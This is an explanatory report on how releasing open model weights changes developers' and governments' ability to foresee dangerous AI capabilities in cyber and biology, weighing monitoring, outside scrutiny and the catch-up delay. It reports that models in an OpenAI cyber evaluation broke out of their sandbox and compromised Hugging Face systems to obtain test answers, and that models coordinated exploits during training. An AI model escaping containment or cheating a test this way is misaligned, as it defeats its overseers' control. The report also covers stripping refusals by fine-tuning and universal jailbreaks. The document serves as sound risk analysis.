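# How publicly released model weights affect developers' ability to anticipate dangerous AI capabilities

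## Open weights and the signals that warn of dangerous capabilities

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with the model's code they are enough to run it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI in China publish open-weight models, as do Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab in the United States. The developer of a closed-weight model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights and lets other people use the model only through a service the developer controls.

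AI developers and governments try to learn what a model could do in areas such as cyberattack and biological weapons before anyone uses it for harm. Much of this work relies on the developer being able to monitor, change or withdraw a model after release. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer do this for copies that other people hold, but far more people can examine the model. Researchers disagree about the net effect on early warning, and the effect varies by source of warning.

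### What publishing the weights allows

Today's leading models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. A weight is the strength of one connection. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set the weights, starting with a stage called pre-training. The developer feeds the model an immense quantity of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 for frontier language models (the most capable at a given date).

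Post-training covers all training after pre-training. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs the developer wants and penalises others. Developers use both to add skills and to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, so that it gains some of the other's ability. Bengio and colleagues cite a case in which DeepSeek fine-tuned a model on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, reportedly for about $10,000, not counting pre-training. Anyone who downloads a model therefore gets the expensive pre-training for free and pays only for the changes they make.

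Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software comes under a licence that lets anyone use and change it with few conditions. Most open-weight developers withhold their training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta does with Llama. A fully open release includes weights, code and data. The difference matters for anticipating dangerous capabilities because outsiders with only the weights can test what a model does but cannot repeat its training.

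*Beyond the Binary* (2026) points to wide differences in capability and risk among the ten most downloaded open-weight models. The worry about early warning applies to the few models near the frontier, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) limit their proposals in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* to those. Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, and the developer Z.AI produced the framework together.

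A user who has the weights can fine-tune the model for a new purpose, merge it with other models, compress it to run more cheaply, remove its safeguards or build it into an agent that acts on a computer. The user can then share the result. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that none of this requires the original developer's cooperation or even knowledge. This freedom also lets hospitals keep patient data on their own machines, speakers of small languages adapt a model that no company would adapt for them, and safety researchers study the model's internal workings.

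A developer that withholds a model's weights can still release them later, but it cannot recall weights it has already released. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users but does not affect copies already on private machines.

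### Five early-warning signals

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. For example, a model that helps design a biological experiment does not supply the materials, so it may help a novice only a little but a well-equipped laboratory a good deal. Anticipating dangerous capabilities therefore requires predicting both what a model will be able to do and how much closer that will bring a particular person or group to causing harm. Developers and governments draw on five signals, which differ in what they show, who sees them and how much notice they give.

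Trends in computing power and benchmark scores give the earliest warning. Computing power depends on chips and buildings that outsiders can count, and Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Outsiders can therefore partly foresee growth in training compute well before the models appear, which helps explain why some laws use training compute to decide when duties apply. But compute does not show which skills a model will have, and since early 2025 a growing share of improvement has come from post-training and from letting models calculate for longer when they answer. Analysts therefore also follow scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score on this index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September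 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

How much warning a trend gives depends on its slope, which can change. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of cyber task, in human expert time, that a model completes four times out of five. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reaching tasks of a little over four hours would take four more doublings. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length doubled every eight months, so this would take 32 months. Its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months per doubling would shorten that to about 19 months. Claude Mythos Preview followed in April 2026, about seven months after Sonnet 4.5, and completed all six of AISI's tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Six tasks are weak evidence for any exact figure,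 but someone who had planned by the trend would have been badly late.

Anyone can follow the scores of public models, although Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that even these models are getting harder to measure. Trends inside a company are harder for outsiders to follow. METR, the nonprofit where Kinniment and her co-authors work, examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. So few people have the evidence that would best help them anticipate new capabilities, and commercial rivalry limits what they share.

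Evaluations before release are narrower and more direct. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a particular model can do, or help a person do, a task that could cause severe harm. The developer sees the result first, sometimes together with a government institute or a hired tester. The warning time is the time between the test and the release, which is longer if the developer also tests versions still in training. After such tests, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

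A test that finds no dangerous capability is weaker evidence than one that finds it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests are generally not enough to rule out a harmful capability, and that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. Models are also increasingly able to tell a test from real use. Sometimes the warning comes from an unplanned incident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had broken out of their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face to get answers to the test. CSIS cites a timeline by which models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits weeks earlier. OpenAI patched the immediate flaws and resumed training. Only OpenAI could see this earlier activity, and it did not treat it as a warning of what came next.

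A staged or limited release gives a model to a small group before everyone else, such as security firms, academic researchers or paying customers whose identity the developer has checked. These users have tools and habits that the developer's own testers lack, so they can find uses that no one thought to test. The developer and its chosen partners see the findings, and the length of the stage determines how much warning they get. Z.AI first had vetted security partners test its open-weight model GLM-5.3, then offered access through a hosted service, and released the weights last.

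Once a model is in wide use, the developer's own service produces records of what people attempt with it, including what they attempt with bad intent. Much of the evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in cyber operations comes from companies' security analyses. Only the developer sees the raw records and decides what to publish. Misuse of the current model has already begun by the time it appears in the records, but they may provide early warning about the model's successor. The records are also incomplete, because the developer sees requests and answers but often little of what users do with the answers afterwards.

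The last signal is comparison with models that others have released. A developer that trails the frontier can look at what stronger models already do, and what people do with them, and expect its own model to reach the same capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the lag behind the frontier as preparation time for defenders, and puts it at 4 to 7 months for the open-weight models it tested in 2026. Governments and outside researchers can make the same comparison with any model they can access. A developer at the frontier has no stronger public model to look at, so this signal gives it no warning.

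### What happens to the signals after release

The table applies to a single model, from the day its weights become available to all.

| Signal | After the weights are public | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trends in training compute and benchmark scores | Contested: strengthened or weakened | Anyone can repeat the tests, but compute figures leave out later changes |
| Evaluations before release | Weakened; how far is contested | Others can raise the model's ability after the test |
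| Staged or limited release | Lost | Nobody can restrict access any longer |
| Records of use and misuse | Lost for downloaded copies; unchanged on the developer's own service | Private copies send nothing back |
| Comparison with models others have released | Strengthened; its use in release decisions is contested | The model becomes a lasting baseline for everyone |

The loss of warning signals is the least disputed effect of releasing weights. Many developers of open-weight models also run a hosted service and can still collect its records. But users with something to hide have good reason to switch to a private copy, so the remaining records probably cover more innocent use. Tse and colleagues suggest some substitutes: patterns of abuse on comparable closed services, technical monitoring of modified copies that people post publicly, and shared incident reports. They add that these do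 not fully restore developers' view of how their models are used.

A developer can stage a release only before publishing the model's weights. Later findings are still useful, but the developer can no longer respond to them by narrowing access. The decision to publish weights therefore matters separately from the decision to offer a service. DeepSeek's risk policy of 3 December 2026 separates the two. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company now requires one approval for hosting a model and another for publishing its weights.

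Open weights make past progress easier to measure, but they can make the next dangerous model harder to predict. Researchers can run the same copy of a published model on a new test years later, whereas a company may alter or retire a closed model at any time. But if a small team can add a skill to someone else's weights through cheap fine-tuning, without a large training run, the growth of training compute gives little warning of what that team will produce.

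Open weights make models easier to compare because every developer and evaluator can download the same reference model. The dispute is over using these comparisons to justify a release. A developer may argue that its model adds little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing models and tools already create. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can add up to a large total over successive releases, even when each looks acceptable. Each published model also raises the baseline against which the next developer measures its own.

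### Why a released model has no single level of ability

An evaluation score depends on both the model and how it is used. Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into getting a model to show its full ability, including the instructions, the tools, the number of tries and the amount of text the model may produce while working. AISI capped that amount at 2.5 million tokens, or pieces of text, for each task in its cyber suite. GPT-5.5 fully solved five of the six longest tasks under the cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt without it. AISI keeps the cap so that results stay comparable over time, and accepts that the results understate what the models can do.

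Further training also changes a model's score. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and in three of ten attempts the newer one completed a simulated network attack that no model had completed before. The developer did that training and gave AISI access to the result. When weights are public, anyone with the skill and computing power can train a new version without having to submit it for testing.

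Suppose a developer has decided to withhold the weights of any model that solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks. Its new model solves 20% as shipped, 35% with better tools and more attempts, and 50% after further training on similar tasks. If the developer keeps the weights, it decides who may train the model further and can watch what users do with better tools, so the two lower figures are a fair guide to what its customers can achieve. If it publishes the weights, the 50% figure is the relevant one, and users may exceed even that if someone later builds better tools.

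The forecast also depends on whether the developer uses scores from shipped models or modified copies. Suppose the current model solves 20% as shipped, and the previous one, released a year earlier, solved 10%. A straight line through those scores reaches 40% in another two years, but a modified copy of the current model already exceeds 40%. Some developers respond by trying to build the most dangerous version themselves before anyone else can. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes doing this for gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity. This narrows the gap between the tested model and the one an attacker might build, to the extent that the developer's attempt is as good as the attacker's.

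## Three views of what open release does to early warning

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that outsiders can change a released model in ways its developer never tested. People disagree about how this affects early warning. Some emphasize that the developer can no longer monitor or correct the model. Others emphasize that many more people can examine it. A third group focuses mainly on the delay between closed-weight and open-weight models, during which the closed models show what open ones will soon be able to do.

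Some of the best-known people in this debate also have money at stake. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, contrasts Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models, with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants more caution. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. These interests are a reason to judge the arguments on their merits, though they don't make either man wrong.

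### Release removes the means of detection

Tse and colleagues point out that a developer without records of how people use its model can no longer trace a misuse back to its source. A single suspicious request means little, but a company may recognise a planned attack if it can use those records to connect the request to the same customer's earlier ones and to similar requests from other accounts. An investigator who finds harmful code on a victim's computer may not even be able to tell which model helped to write it.

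Corrections also become optional for users, because the developer can only publish a better version and hope that people install it. Bengio and colleagues add that products built on an open-weight model inherit its flaws. If many products use the same few models, one undiscovered flaw can cause many of them to fail at about the same time.

The developer also has to forecast what a population of modified copies will do. Tse and colleagues describe this as reasoning about a distribution of possible variants, and they sort the people who might produce them by skill, from ordinary users who change nothing to organisations with resources like the developer's own. These differences in skill matter less because people share their work. If a professional team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, anyone able to run the model can have an unguarded copy. A forecast based on what the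 typical user can do alone would therefore be too low.

Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025), counted some 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately trained to have no safeguards. The count shows that the practice is common, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous the models are. Many are probably small and much less capable than frontier models, and a model that has stopped refusing requests has not necessarily learned anything new. The training may only expose an ability the model already had, which is still a problem for a developer who saw the model refuse during testing and missed the ability.

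*Beyond the Binary*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, notes that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training while adapting it for ordinary purposes, and that standard tests often fail to show this. Users who don't know that anything has changed can't report it. The Centre worries more that, without tracking or evaluation in advance, people may discover that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after it has been released and misused. It also warns against treating the lack of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety.

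Researchers are trying to recover some of the visibility that developers lose when weights are released. Casper and colleagues describe methods for hiding an identifying mark in a model's weights and for inferring whether one model descends from another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes these tracing tools because prevention alone is not reliable once weights are public. The problem of making the marks survive further training is still unsolved. Even a perfect mark would identify a model only after someone had found a copy or its output, so tracing is likely to help investigators more than forecasters.

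Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, doubts that developers of closed models see the attackers who matter most. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on services where dedicated teams watch for them and block them. If so, the records lost through open release would have contained little about skilled attackers anyway. AI companies have nevertheless caught criminals and state-associated groups using their services, so at least some attackers accept the risk of being watched or fail to consider it. Saxe's argument also depends partly on open-weight models being good, because attackers can then avoid monitored services without settling for a much weaker tool.

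Closed models have safety failures too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get past a model's refusals on many topics, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies can at least repair those models. People who stress the loss of detection need only believe that the owners of closed services can learn from a failure and act on it, even if those services aren't secure.

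Few of them want to end open release. The Centre for Future Generations wants openness to depend on demonstrated safety, with more caution for more capable models. Casper and colleagues want developers to widen access in stages.

### Release adds observers

The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework gives one of the fuller accounts of what outsiders gain from open weights. Z.AI publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning is easy to follow. Outsiders testing a closed model through its service see only inputs and outputs, and the company may refuse the questions they need to ask. Access to the weights lets them study the calculations in between and compare the developer's claims with what the model does. Tse and colleagues also note that testers can use the same freely available tools as real attackers, making simulated attacks more realistic.

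On this view, a developer's private records are a narrow source of warning because the company chooses what to look for and what to share. An open letter organised by Microsoft made this point in July 2026. It was signed by 235 companies, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, quotes its warning that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". He reads the letter as an attempt to head off US government limits on open-weight models. Many of the signatories would gain from cheap models that anyone can run, though their point about hidden failures still holds.

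According to Bengio and colleagues, a wider pool of testers makes it more likely that someone will find a harmful flaw. It does not guarantee this, because many people may run a model without any of them testing whether it can help with biological weapons, and anyone who does test for this may lack the specialist knowledge to interpret the result.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued for outside scrutiny in April 2026, just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to a small set of partners. Many people feared what would happen when an open-weight model matched its hacking ability. Lambert replied in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that having strong open-weight models close to the dangerous level makes the danger easier to assess. Without such models, he argued, everyone has to rely on one private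 company to judge the security of infrastructure that the whole world uses, which he did not consider sustainable.

Lambert also recalled that people had raised similar alarms about OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that both had passed. Two false alarms about weaker models are weak evidence about a stronger one. He conceded that Mythos was a harder case, because the weakness of the world's software is a more tangible problem than the dangers people had imagined for GPT-4. He said he could not judge from outside how much expert knowledge had gone into training Mythos, and so how hard it would be to match, or how much defenders could repair during months of private access.

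Lambert's more original argument is that very large models are free to download but expensive to run. He guessed that a model with eight trillion weights would need around 100 high-end chips, at roughly $10,000 a day, and asked readers not to treat the figure as exact. That cost would stop a curious teenager but not a well-funded criminal group or a state. It would also stop many of the academics and volunteers on whom the case for outside scrutiny depends. These limits on misuse and scrutiny would hold at least until someone made a smaller version that worked nearly as well.

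By October Lambert was less sure, and he reopened the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) after a run of critical software vulnerabilities that people had begun to call "Black October". He thought the month marked the point at which the cyber risks of AI started to become real. But he also took reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system was working, because people were rushing to make repairs. The surge in disclosed flaws doesn't by itself show what open-weight models contributed, because defenders with closed models find and report flaws too.

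Ryan Greenblatt, who works on the risk that people lose control of AI, gave numerical estimates for both sides of the question. In 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic technical education make weapons such as biological ones. Soon afterward, Greenblatt estimated that open-weight models at that level would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation (the average across possible outcomes) than if only closed models with good safeguards had the ability.

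Most of that figure comes from a small chance of an enormous disaster. Greenblatt thought such models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. He counts such a pandemic as killing 30 million people, so a 0.1-point rise would mean 30,000 deaths a year on average. To reach 100,000, the rise would have to be about three times as large, or some of the pandemics would have to be much worse. He called the estimate quite uncertain and said it depended heavily on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are.

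Greenblatt weighed two benefits against this. Safety researchers outside the AI companies could retrain the model however they liked, study a version that refuses nothing, and examine its internal activity. The public would also become more aware of AI's capabilities and risks. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and thought open weights would probably reduce this and some other large risks enough to outweigh the deaths. Even so, he would not campaign for such releases, and he said a company making one on its own authority would be acting aggressively.

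He expected open release to become harmful on balance once models could speed up AI research substantially, by perhaps 50%, or could copy and sustain themselves without human help. He also saw it as a drawback if a release revealed advanced training methods that other leading developers did not have. He thought the benefits would be much smaller if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their closed models. Most of what he values in open weights is therefore access for researchers, which a developer could grant without publishing anything.

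Public awareness is harder to replace, because officials may discount a company's statement that its own model is dangerous but can hardly discount what their own staff have seen a model do. But by the time people learn what a model can do from its public weights, anyone who wants to misuse the model has it too.

### The delay as the warning

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new biological weapons, that enough malicious people exist to expect attempts, and that society cannot yet reliably prevent them. She disagrees that the only answer is to keep such models out of people's hands indefinitely.

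Toner bases her argument on two cost trends. Training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of matching any particular level of ability falls quickly once someone has reached it. She says it is often only a couple of years before something that needed a world-class computing cluster will run on a high-end gaming chip.

Suppose it costs $100 million to train the first model that can help a novice attack a power grid, and that the cost of matching it then falls by two thirds each year. The cost would be about $33 million after one year and about $1.2 million after four. A government that inspects every training run above $10 million would catch new models with this ability for just over two years, and would miss cheaper ones after that. It would still catch the most advanced models, because their cost keeps rising.

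This is why Toner separates frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing has a frontier target, and can concentrate on the few largest projects. Stopping terrorists from using AI to make a known virus is a fixed-capability target, which requires watching more people and more computers every year. She compares fixed-capability targets to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could start with a few enrichment plants, but because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, they would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, using controls that became more intrusive and less effective over time.

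Toner calls the remaining delay an adaptation buffer: a limited period in which people know what malicious users will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. People learn what is coming from closed models at the frontier, and the period ends when open-weight models catch up. Governments could use the time to help operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, to build new AI abilities into widely used defensive software, and to plan for recovery from a major attack. For biological threats, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as examples.

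The buffer can be lengthened by delaying wide access to the ability or by forecasting it better. Toner welcomes the existing habit of keeping the newest models private for some months or years. To see how forecasting helps, suppose a closed model reaches an ability in January and an open-weight model follows in September, a lag of eight months. If nobody recognises the ability until April, defenders have a buffer of only five months. If good tests and trend data had let people predict it clearly the previous October, the buffer would have been eleven months. Early-warning work can therefore lengthen the buffer even when it does not slow the release.

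Toner's own example is OpenAI's statement, in documents accompanying its Deep Research tool, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. She considered this forecast clear enough to say that the buffer for this ability had already begun. She also praises companies for running trials that measure how much a model helps people with such tasks.

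She acknowledges that the plan could fail. If AI advances very quickly, several new threats may arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval, and she is pessimistic about humanity's chances in that case. The buffer may also be too short to complete the necessary repairs. Perhaps the most difficult possibility for her argument is that someone finds a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking. People would already have the weights, so the technique could be used without a new release and there would be no time to prepare. A developer of closed models could see such a technique work in its own tests and limit access. Better forecasting may not answer this objection from people who worry about losing control over released copies.

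The buffer also depends on closed developers telling others what they have found. When a company restricts a model to a few partners and publishes little, most defenders do not know exactly what to prepare for. Lambert's complaint about Mythos applies here, though he shares much of Toner's outlook. He estimated that open-weight models would take 6 to 18 months to catch up, and has called that delay a "total blessing".

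For some abilities the buffer may already be running out. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* discusses a call from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, for organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In Lawfare's reading, the agencies no longer believe that anyone can confine AI's offensive cyber abilities to well-meaning users. If so, preparation is still worthwhile, but it happens during the attacks as well as before them.

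Defenders can also use open-weight models to prepare. Hugging Face used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more, although The Next Web also quotes a critic who finds this overstated. One successful defence shows that open-weight models can be useful in an emergency, but not that defenders in general will adopt them faster than attackers do.

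### How far the nonproliferation proposal differs

Toner was answering *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper compares advanced AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, and argues that states should keep the most dangerous abilities away from terrorists and small rogue states.

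Their plan has three parts. Under compute security, sellers of advanced AI chips would need a licence that names the buyer, owners would report resales, and the chips could check their own location. Under information security, companies would protect the weights of dangerous models from terrorists and from their own staff. Hendrycks and his co-authors think protecting the weights from the most capable states is implausible, and that public release may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. Under AI security, companies would build safeguards into their services and check the identity of customers, such as virologists, who need sensitive abilities.

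For open-weight models, they propose an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model above certain capability thresholds, for example one as capable as an expert virologist. Such a rule would need a reliable test before release, because it could not be enforced once the weights were public.

Toner reads this as a plan to prevent the spread of dangerous abilities indefinitely, which is a little stronger than what Hendrycks and colleagues wrote. They say that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and gives policymakers time to make society more resilient, which is close to Toner's own reason for welcoming delay. She accepts limited and targeted efforts to slow the spread of an ability, and says that many advocates of nonproliferation turn out, when pressed, to want a delay of a year or two.

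The two sides still disagree about how long controls can work. Hendrycks and his co-authors point to a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard benchmarks, and infer that tracking chips would substantially limit what terrorists can do. But that correlation is compatible with Toner's falling costs, because models trained with more computing power may be better at any one time even as the amount needed for a given task shrinks from year to year. Chip controls would then be good at limiting who can reach the frontier, but would slowly become less effective at limiting who can reach any fixed level of ability. Toner supports some of the same controls as a way to limit access to the frontier.

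There is also a dispute about where effort should go. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that trying to keep advanced models from bad actors may draw money and political attention away from repairing vulnerable systems. A government could in principle do both, but whether it would is a political question that neither side's technical arguments can settle.

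### Which views fit together

The same release can reduce what the developer sees and increase what outsiders see, and some of the best-informed people in the field believe both effects are real. In the talk where he counted the unguarded models, Casper also said it was hard to overstate how beneficial open weights are for safety research and for spreading power more widely. Elizabeth Seger, his co-author on the paper about open technical problems, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a concentration of power.

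To rely on Toner's argument, defenders of monitoring also have to assume that frontier models are closed, or at least that their developers test them and report what they find before others catch up. If the most capable model in the world were open-weight, its release would start and end the warning period on the same day.

Outside scrutiny and delay conflict more directly, because a long delay means that no near-frontier model is public. Researchers can learn a good deal about current dangers from an open-weight model three months behind the frontier, but defenders have little time to prepare. A lag of 18 months gives defenders more time, but what researchers learn from the model may be out of date.

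The Centre for Future Generations suggests a partial compromise: giving verified researchers restricted access to models, as the medical database UK Biobank does with sensitive health data. Outsiders could then examine a model's weights before the public had access to them. But the developer, or whoever vetted the researchers, would still choose who examines the model, which is much of what advocates of open release object to. The arrangement also would not raise public awareness.

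Evidence alone could not settle all of the disagreement, because people also differ on how to weigh deaths in the next few years against a possible AI takeover later, and on how much danger they would accept to keep power from concentrating in a few companies.

### The questions in dispute

On other points, the views depend on facts that people can investigate:

1. Can tests before release show what others will make of the weights? If a developer can find the most dangerous version itself, losing sight of the model afterwards matters less. Casper and colleagues found that developers of frontier open-weight models rarely report such tests.

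2. Do copied designs and distillation make capabilities harder to predict? American companies complain that Chinese developers distil their models. But when Moonshot AI announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, Lawfare reported that Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, did not think distillation could explain its performance. A developer that mostly copies should remain behind the models it learns from, while one with good methods of its own might not.

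3. How soon do open-weight models reach a capability, and how steady is the delay? Toner's plan needs a delay that defenders can count on, and an average conceals the cases in which they had much less time. The delay in cyber ability, which AISI measures separately, may also differ from the delay in general ability.

4. Did anyone see the important releases of 2026 coming? Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which Anthropic calls a major cyberattack risk, and Kimi K3.1 Pro allow a comparison between what people expected and what happened.

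5. Does access to weights help outsiders forecast capabilities? The case for openness as a source of early warning needs evidence that studying one model helps people to predict the next.

6. How do developers decide to release when others already have? If each company treats the last release as a reason for its own, even an accurate forecast may not delay anything.

7. What can governments see, and when? A warning that stays inside a company does not start the clock for anyone else, and officials who learn of an ability when the public does have little time to act on it.

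## Can tests before release show what others will make of the weights?

A developer that is about to publish a model's weights needs to know how dangerous anyone could later make them. Suppose there is a test of some dangerous ability. Write s for a model's score on it, w for the released weights, and B for what an attacker has to spend, counting skill and data as well as money. The developer wants to know

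W(B) = the highest value of s(m(w)), over every modification m that costs no more than B.

A modification can be further training, a new set of tools or simply more attempts. Leaving the model unchanged also counts and uses none of the budget B, so the released model's score is a lower bound on W(B). If the developer tries twenty ways of making the model more dangerous, the best of them gives a better lower bound, but a twenty-first might have done more. Simulated tampering therefore gives a higher lower bound on the worst case, although Tse and colleagues call it a tighter upper bound. An upper bound would need an argument that no modification within the budget could score higher, and running more tests doesn't provide one.

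W(B) also grows over time, because new techniques and cheaper computing bring more modifications within the same budget. Nobody can recall the weights after release, so a developer deciding whether to release them also has to estimate what W(B) will be in later years.

Any estimate of W(B) also depends on the choice of B. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, complains that evaluators often don't say what kind of attacker they assume, so two developers can report the same score for very different attackers. Zhang wants evaluators to write down the attacker's skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they start, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial.

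### OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss

In worst-case fine-tuning, evaluators try to approximate W(B) by building the attacker's version of the model first. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls this a crucial step for open-weight releases. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss (August 2025), whose developer had reported doing this before release.

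OpenAI calls the method malicious fine-tuning and applied it to gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. It covered biology and cybersecurity but left out AI self-improvement because it judged the model far from a dangerous level there. It assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI does not say how long this attacker can keep trying.

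OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its general ability. It then trained the model in biology and cybersecurity. The biology training used a web browser and public and internal datasets, including laboratory protocols in which the model had to find mistakes inserted by o3, another OpenAI model. The cybersecurity training used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text.

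OpenAI compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and its own closed-weight model, o3. The comparison with o3 mattered most because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by a single point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and trailed it on the other three. The extra training had its clearest effect on a set of long questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer and the modified model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Even the modified model scored below the expert baseline of 54% on a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols. The modified model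 was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, though usually by a small margin, and OpenAI had not given the others the same training.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, ran four more tests. On average the modified gpt-oss performed about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. OpenAI concluded overall that the modified model stayed below o3. That is right for its internal tests, but the two were roughly level in SecureBio's. If o3 was close to the High level, the modified gpt-oss may have been close to it too.

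In cybersecurity the extra training achieved little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. OpenAI also tested models on five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a multi-step attack. Every model, including o3, scored 0% on them without hints. Other ways of drawing out ability, such as letting the model choose among several next steps, added at most four percentage points. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them at least once.

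These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The company concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what people could already do in biology but did not significantly advance the frontier.

Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and training the model to browse. Neither helped in cybersecurity, where the original model never refused the test tasks and browsing rarely turned up anything useful. The model failed there mostly because it managed its time badly, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. OpenAI thought this explained why training on hacking had so little effect. But software that helped the model manage long tasks of any kind might therefore raise its hacking score, and OpenAI tested only fairly simple software of that sort. It lists this among the reasons it may have underestimated the model, along with small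 training sets and the possibility of training the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked outside reviewers, including METR, to look at the method before the release. METR saw an early draft of the study, a description of the training data, and results and transcripts from a trial run on a different model, o4-mini. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what it published. METR says these terms didn't change its conclusions, though it removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request.

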